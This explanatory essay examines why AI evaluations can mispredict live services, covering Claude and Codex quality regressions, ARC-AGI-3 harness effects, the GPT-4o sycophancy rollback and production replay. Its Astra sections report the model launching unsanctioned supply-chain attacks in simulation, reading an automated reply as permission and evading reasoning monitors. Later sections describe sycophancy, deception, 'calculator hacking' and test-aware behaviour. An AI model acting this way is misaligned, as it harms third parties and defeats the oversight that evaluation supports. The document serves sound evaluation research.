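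A fault that affects only a small share of requests is also hard to find in an overall score. Suppose Claude answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly on a healthy server and 70% on a wrongly configured one. A tester who can test each kind of server separately needs about 290 questions per kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level, with independent questions). If she can only compare the whole service before and after the fault began, and the fault affects 16% of requests, the average score falls by 1.6 points and she needs about 10,000 questions each time. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.08 points and she needs almost four million each time.

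Anthropic already ran regular evaluations on its systems. Its most important reform was a promise to run them continuously on "true production systems", to catch errors like the one in load balancing. Testing the live service removes the doubt about whether the test servers are set up like the real ones. It doesn't help much with a fault that affects one request in 125, unless the testers also make sure that they reach every type of server and report the scores for each type separately. Anthropic also promised evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions, and tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

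OpenAI made such a comparison by type of hardware a few weeks later, after complaints that its coding tool Codex had got worse. Tibo and the Codex team (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, report that they had seen no problem in their own use of the tool or in their main product metrics. They then evaluated each kind of hardware in the live service, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them. They also found a fault in token selection that, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages in mid-sentence. They did not find a single large cause. Part of the decline that users perceived may have come from connecting Codex to more external tools, since it did better with simple setups in the team's evaluations.

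Sometimes the affected minority is defined by what people ask. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited its model Fable 5 on requests about building advanced language models. The Russian-language news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) states that users got neither a warning nor a different model, and that the company dropped the practice after two days and later called it a mistake. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. They were a deliberate safeguard, not a fault, but a customer's general benchmark would also have missed them. A few questions on the restricted subject might have revealed them.

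### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, is the best-documented account of a similar episode since. The problems came from Claude Code's harness, the software that manages the model's context, gives it tools and runs its steps. The servers worked properly this time. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that the tool seemed slower and less intelligent to users, and that some suspected Anthropic was trying to save money. Anthropic traced the problems to three changes, each with a different relation to its tests.

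On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good trade-off, but its customers disagreed. They could have changed the setting back, but most did not, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had measured the loss correctly, but they could not show how much it mattered to users.

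The second change was a faulty attempt to save computation. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour's break. Instead, it kept deleting it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also forced the service to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a temporary store, which probably explains why some customers used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

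This fault got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (tests of small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. To expose it, a test conversation has to sit idle for an hour and then continue for several more turns, and few do. Even Anthropic staff who worked that way were unlikely to notice the fault, because two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on internal systems, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

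The third change was a sentence in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. To make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic added the instruction to the live prompt on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers ran ablation tests: they removed individual lines of the prompt and measured the effect on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

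The API, through which other companies send requests directly to Claude, worked normally throughout. A customer who tested the model that way in early April would have correctly found nothing wrong with it. Continuous evaluation of the servers would also have missed these faults, because they arose in the software that prepares the requests. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to release changes that might reduce quality more gradually.

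### From complaint to cause

In both episodes, users of the whole service were the first to show that something was wrong, but their complaints gave little indication of where to look. In 2025, the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random deterioration.

Engineers had to isolate parts of the system to find the causes. For the third fault of 2025, they wrote a short program that ran only the approximate ranking method and reproduced the error. The same program gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a component test on the wrong hardware would have missed the fault. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

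The Codex investigation shows that such tests can also rule parts out. Tibo's team found that the software between users and the model was adding two extra line breaks to the description of the available tools, but concluded after further analysis that they did no harm. The team also ruled out the web search function and two months of prompt changes. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which engineers use to turn individual functions on and off, to reduce the number of possibilities it had to examine. Customers' reports became more useful once the team could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

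A company that builds on someone else's model can't inspect it in this way, but it can watch for changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study that sent hourly requests to 189 live services from 10 providers for more than four months and compared the probabilities they returned for a single token. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked two providers about the changes, neither would give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and has run on 131 services.

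Such monitoring can show a customer that its earlier test results may be out of date. It doesn't show whether the service has become better or worse, and, like any average, it can miss a fault that affects only a minority of requests. A monitor sending one request an hour in early August 2025 would have reached Anthropic's wrongly configured servers only about once every five days. Ordinary checks of whether a service is running are even less useful, because a service can pass them while its answers drift, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out.

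There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that covered an entire production system, from incoming data to the consequences for users. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tried it in live operation.

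## GPT-6 Astra tested in different configurations

Anthropic did not intend its tests to differ from its live service. Two outside testers chose such differences deliberately when they tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes AI benchmarks, ran the model in two harnesses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran it with some of its safeguards switched off. Both had good reasons, but applying their results to the service that customers use requires some argument.

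### One benchmark, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan the moves. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs, compared with the median person who completed the same level.

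ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the same games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ in what the model can carry over from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work (OpenAI calls this compaction).

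Suppose the model works out on its twelfth move that a blue switch opens a door on the far side of the board. In the Standard harness, it has to put this in its notes or work it out again later. In the Provider Adapter, the reasoning is still available on move thirty.

ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
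|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Even with reasoning switched off, the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than the Standard harness did at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

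The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort (oddly, low effort did worse than none). In the Provider Adapter, the score barely changes, partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ. A company that tested only with the Provider Adapter might conclude that it could turn reasoning down without hurting performance. That could be badly wrong if its own product discarded the model's reasoning after every request.

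### Comparing models and predicting a product

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each model came with its maker's own software, a higher score might only mean better software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

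The same interface may not suit every model equally well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's scores. In one game, Sol completed all six levels, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. If the 7.8% had tripled too, Sol would have scored about 23%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra point the same way. A model trained to build on its earlier reasoning may do badly in a harness that discards that reasoning, while one that takes good notes loses less. Rules different from the Standard harness's might therefore change the gaps between models' scores or even their order.

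Comparisons with people raise the same difficulty. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their own reasoning and had no scratch pad. The Standard harness gives Astra a scratch pad but doesn't let it keep its reasoning, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions for people in this respect. ARC Prize would reply that a truly general AI should manage with the Standard harness anyway. It is stricter about a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

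The 99.9% result is the better starting point for predicting a product's performance if the product retains reasoning and uses compaction. Some products don't, and one that normally does can stop. The fault in Claude Code in spring 2026 deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which unintentionally made the live service somewhat more like the Standard harness.

Even with the right harness, the score is weak evidence of how well a bank's assistant would handle refunds, because the conditions of use and the outcome measured are different. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. It now publishes both scores with the harness labelled, so readers can pick the one that fits their question.

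### A simulation with the classifiers off

UK AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Several AI agents had recently done so when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. In one incident, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's own agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The report also says that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. OpenAI says the internet access was meant to make the test more like a human attacker's situation. UK AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they could use the access for, and it considers this a possible cause of the incident.

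In UK AISI's next test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models generated the whole environment that Astra appeared to be working in, so none of its actions had any effect outside the test. Astra's task was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. The institute ran the test before the model's public release and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block unauthorised attacks. This let the institute measure what the model attempts when the filters don't block it.

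Astra went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software the victims rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

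Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Because no person answered Astra's requests, the 29.2% is hard to apply to a service with human users. A customer asked the same question might well say no, which would lower Astra's rate but not Sol's. As with the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, using a substitute for a person may affect the result.

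### What the simulation says about the released service

The released service differs from the simulation on all four points, and the differences don't all push the rate in the same direction.

| Point | Simulation | Released service | Likely effect on the live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | Pre-release Astra without cyber classifiers | Released Astra with classifiers and monitoring | Lower, if the safeguards catch what this model attempts |
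| Configuration | UK AISI's instructions and automated replies | Customers' own instructions, sometimes with a person to answer questions | Could go either way |
| Conditions of use | A cybersecurity evaluation in a simulated world | Work of many kinds, some of it on real systems | Probably lower for ordinary work; unclear for cybersecurity work |
| Outcome measured | Completed supply-chain attacks | Any unauthorised action that does harm | Higher, because more kinds of action count |

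The simulation is most useful for specifying the safeguards. OpenAI says that safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking abilities have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. UK AISI's result is evidence that unauthorised actions are a real danger. The simulated user made a legitimate request, so a filter that checked only for suspicious requests would not have blocked it. The safeguards also have to monitor the model's actions, possibly over many steps, even when the instructions are clear.

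UK AISI obtained the 29.2% on a kind of task in which other agents had already gone wrong, after removing the filters meant to prevent the failure, so it is not the service's failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation for the release, similarly says that OpenAI built many of its own tests from difficult cases and that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. To estimate the service's failure rate from the simulation, one would also need to know how often the safeguards stop the attacks this model attempts.

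The figure for the model without safeguards is a worst case for the service with them only if adding a safeguard never makes an attack more likely. That is usually true, but an agent that runs into a filter may look for a way around it, and a company that trusts the filter may give the agent wider access or check its work less often.

It also assumes that nothing else about the live service raises the rate. Customers' tasks might give the model more reason to attack than the simulated ones did, and the released version might be more inclined to attack than the version UK AISI tested. The institute names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. If Astra noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved better because of them, the rate on real systems could be higher. It could also be lower, if the model was more willing to attack because it thought nothing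 was real.

If a harness with better memory can raise a game score from 62.7% to 99.9%, it might also help an agent finish an attack that it would otherwise have abandoned. In a summary of its other work, AISI reports that an agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. A customer with a better harness or a higher computing limit than AISI's might therefore see more completed attacks from the same model with the same inclinations. Even if all these assumptions hold, the 29.2% is an upper limit for only one kind of attack. Astra's other unauthorised actions in the simulation would also count as failures in a live service.

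Tests of ability, by contrast, usually give a lower bound on what a model can do. In December 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether models could break into a well-defended simulated company network, again with the safeguards disabled. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports the institute's view that this shows the models' minimum capabilities. A better harness, a bigger budget or human help could improve the result.

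Parts of the setup also made the task easier, so the result is a minimum for what the models can do against this network, but not necessarily against a defended one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several advantages the models had, including the lack of any human or AI defenders and a configuration error that gave them a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

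UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) separates its results from any claim about the public service, stating that they do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged. This describes the scope of the results fairly but leaves open how well the safeguards work.

### The case for testing the model apart

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, sets out both sides of the question and concludes that evaluators should test the system as a whole, with its built-in tools. The paper predicts that the model will become harder to isolate, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the components may not be separable. A score for the model alone also won't represent how the system performs with its tools.

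The paper concedes that whole-system testing makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Such testing also makes it less clear which ability is being measured. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its recall. The paper leaves this to be settled test by test, but recommends at least giving people in the comparison group the same tools.

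Safeguards can hide abilities and inclinations in much the same way. If UK AISI had left the classifiers on and they had blocked every attack, all three OpenAI models would have scored zero, and the test would not have shown that Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. GPT-5.5 scored zero even with the classifiers off, which could mean either that it showed restraint or that it wasn't good enough at hacking. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Astra and the older models, because UK AISI says Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more generally at a higher rate.

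The need to compare models is a strong reason to test them on their own, but comparisons also depend on the test conditions. In the system card, OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal use, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. UK AISI found Astra much worse than Sol. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI's tasks came from everyday programming, UK AISI's scenarios resembled known incidents, and the two tests counted different things. A customer who wants help with code should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, while bearing in mind that OpenAI was assessing its own product. UK AISI's result is more of a concern for customers who want an agent for security testing.

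Testing the model without its safeguards is also useful because those safeguards may change or fail. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is acceptable. Its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, also leave out the production classifiers, and the system card says they measure only one layer of protection. These results indicate how much protection would remain if an attacker got past the classifiers. For users under 18, by contrast, OpenAI tested Astra with the age-specific protections in place. Those scores are closer to what a teenager would experience, but they are less informative about what would happen if the service mistook the teenager for an adult.

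A safeguard can also become less effective when the model behind it changes. Part of OpenAI's monitoring reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The system card reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors, but mainly in tests where it was told to, so this doesn't show that it evades them in ordinary use. Even so, a monitor's success rate measured with Sol would need to be checked again with Astra.

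Different customers may have different safeguards at the same time. OpenAI offers Astra in ChatGPT, through its API and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, and companies can build their own products on it. After the December test, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. The company said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against risky cybersecurity requests and that customers who wanted broader access had to pass an additional security review. A test of the standard service would provide little evidence about what customers with broader access get. A test without safeguards is a starting point for them, but they still have to test the model with the permissions, tools and filters they use.

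## GPT-4o in April 2025: a faulty update that passed its tests

A trial inside the live service avoids most of the differences that make the Astra results hard to apply, but it can still measure the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI let a small number of people try an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. They seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later, the company was trying to limit the damage because the update flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said.

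Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through answers that please the people judging them but are no better. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea and even support delusions and destructive plans.

### How the update went wrong

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring criteria include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal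 based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them in one model, and each of these had looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The separate tests therefore missed an effect of the combination. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the contribution of each change.

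Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency measure before the rollback, so the two versions could have differed even if the original prompt hadn't caused the flattery.

### The evidence before the release

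OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the finished update.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | No obstacle to release | An ordinary user looking for approval was not the main concern |
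| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's answers felt helpful and appropriate | Some testers felt that something was slightly off | Nobody identified sycophancy, and the doubts were hard to quantify |
| Trial with real users | Thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | Approval partly rewarded the fault |

The trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of the others. It came close to the later release on the first three points of comparison, because OpenAI tested the updated model, in its own product, with people who brought their own questions. It failed on the fourth, the outcome measured. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, then treated that approval as a sign that the model had improved. A good result was therefore evidence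 that the training had worked, but only weak evidence that the answers were better for the people who received them.

OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' vague unease was reason enough to withhold an update with good scores and a successful trial. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. A company that stopped for every such remark might release very little, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Still, of the four kinds of evidence, only the testers' doubts hinted at the fault, perhaps because testers could notice things that nobody had decided to measure.

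OpenAI had also foreseen the risk of sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that its Model Spec, the written guidelines for how its models should behave, has a section against it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet become part of the release process.

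A cheap component test might have been more useful here than the realistic trial. Testers could have given the model a few hundred bad business plans and unfounded suspicions, without any real users, and counted how often it endorsed them. This would have been less realistic, but it would have measured the update's sycophancy directly.

### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

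In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Users can rate an answer as soon as they read it, but they may not learn for months whether the advice was good.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, block a release even when user trials went well. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

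By December OpenAI was using trials with real users to measure deception. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of the traffic from A/B tests before its release. Automated monitors checked the model's reasoning for problems such as invented facts and false claims about tools. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons would have been little use for this, because a user may well approve of an answer that contains a convincing invented fact.

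### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An A/B test exposes real people to a model before the company knows its faults. Production replay avoids this by having the new model answer old conversations. Three OpenAI researchers described an early version of the method on the company's alignment blog in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) then compared predictions from replay with what happened after release.

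Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a dispute with her landlord, read the answer and then asked whether she could stop paying rent. The researchers keep only the conversation through her second question. GPT-5.4 writes a new answer, and another model grades it. She never sees the new answer, so it can't mislead her.

The researchers randomly choose the points at which to cut conversations from recent traffic, so common requests appear more often than rare ones. They used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software first removed account identifiers and other identifying information. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

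The researchers then run an automated search of the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For the known kinds, they give the grader fixed instructions and count how often each kind occurs. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds, from hateful content to claims of having finished work that the model hadn't done. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the rates.

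OpenAI first tried this before a release with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The prediction was for the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in the live service.

The table compares the researchers' final predictions with the observed rates for seven of the 20 kinds, chosen to include good and bad predictions.

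| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
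| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers say their automated search would have found it before that release, but they ran the search only afterwards.

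OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000. The researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between two models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

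Replay did less well against a much simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score on the researchers' chosen statistical measure was no better. The researchers attribute this partly to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 being similar in many respects. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, replay had the smaller error for eight. These are the changes a company most needs to know about, but it can't tell before the release which rates will change. If replay predicts a big increase, the cause may be the new model or an error in the replay.

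Williams and colleagues registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out, they improved their software and registered new predictions on 20 April. The new predictions therefore came after the release, but a day before they looked at the results, so they could not fit the predictions to the outcome. They later corrected two errors in the methods they were comparing replay with, and both corrections made replay look worse.

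To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the original rates had to come from the test setup or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. The researchers suspect the software that generated the answers, which differed from the live service's, and say they have since fixed this. As with Claude in 2025, the same model behaved differently when different software ran it.

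### Whether the model knows it is a test

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model that notices a test may behave better, which was UK AISI's main reservation about its Astra simulation. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, treats evaluation awareness as a reason why test results may not carry over to real use.

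*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced test results. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model. In the experiments he describes, covert harmful behaviour became more frequent when researchers removed the awareness and rarer when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

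Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the conversation came from a test. They searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched that reasoning for any thoughts about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming.

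| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test, when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
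| AIME (maths competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Conventional tests are easy to recognise, mostly from features of their format, such as an exam question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the maths problems as tests, but it rarely reasoned about graders unprompted while solving them. A maths problem also has the same answer whether or not it is a test. Recognising the test is a more serious problem in tests of scheming, where a model can do well just by behaving itself while it thinks someone is watching.

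None of the three measures is fully reliable. In discussing the realism of its own automated audits, Anthropic notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody knows how well calibrated models are when asked afterwards whether a conversation was realistic. The close match between replay and real use is still reassuring, since such errors should affect both similarly. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and a newer model may notice subtler signs of a test. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

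Another remedy changes the model instead of the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes changing a model's internal activations during a test so that it behaves as it would in use. The researchers demonstrated this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. The method can be used with any set of prompts, but the altered model is not exactly the one customers get, so someone has to argue that the change affected only the model's awareness of being tested.

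### What replay can't show

Privacy rules determine which conversations OpenAI can replay. The main study excluded people who don't share their data, temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and all API use. It also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons. If a bank built its assistant on the API, the sample would include none of its customers' conversations with that assistant, so the bank would have to replay its own records.

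Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Replaying public conversations is useful for a rough outside check but too inaccurate for a precise claim about the live service.

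Replaying old conversations also misses new kinds of request, which may appear when a feature launches or people's habits change. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A replay of year-old conversations would have included few of the people for whom sycophancy was most dangerous.

Replay also ends after one answer, so the user can't react to it. If the new model praises a bad plan, the test doesn't show whether the user becomes more attached to the plan or whether the model praises it more warmly the next time. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating further turns, but they looked only at the behaviours they were tracking. Detecting sycophancy may take longer conversations, since OpenAI itself remarked on interactions that develop over time.

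OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, so OpenAI continues to use difficult prompts and simulated attacks to look for such faults.

Tools cause a different problem, because a programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other services. By the time of the replay the files have changed, and letting an untested model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. (Replaying an incident with a long-running agent raises the same difficulty.) Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' replies, working from about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the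 code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some services.

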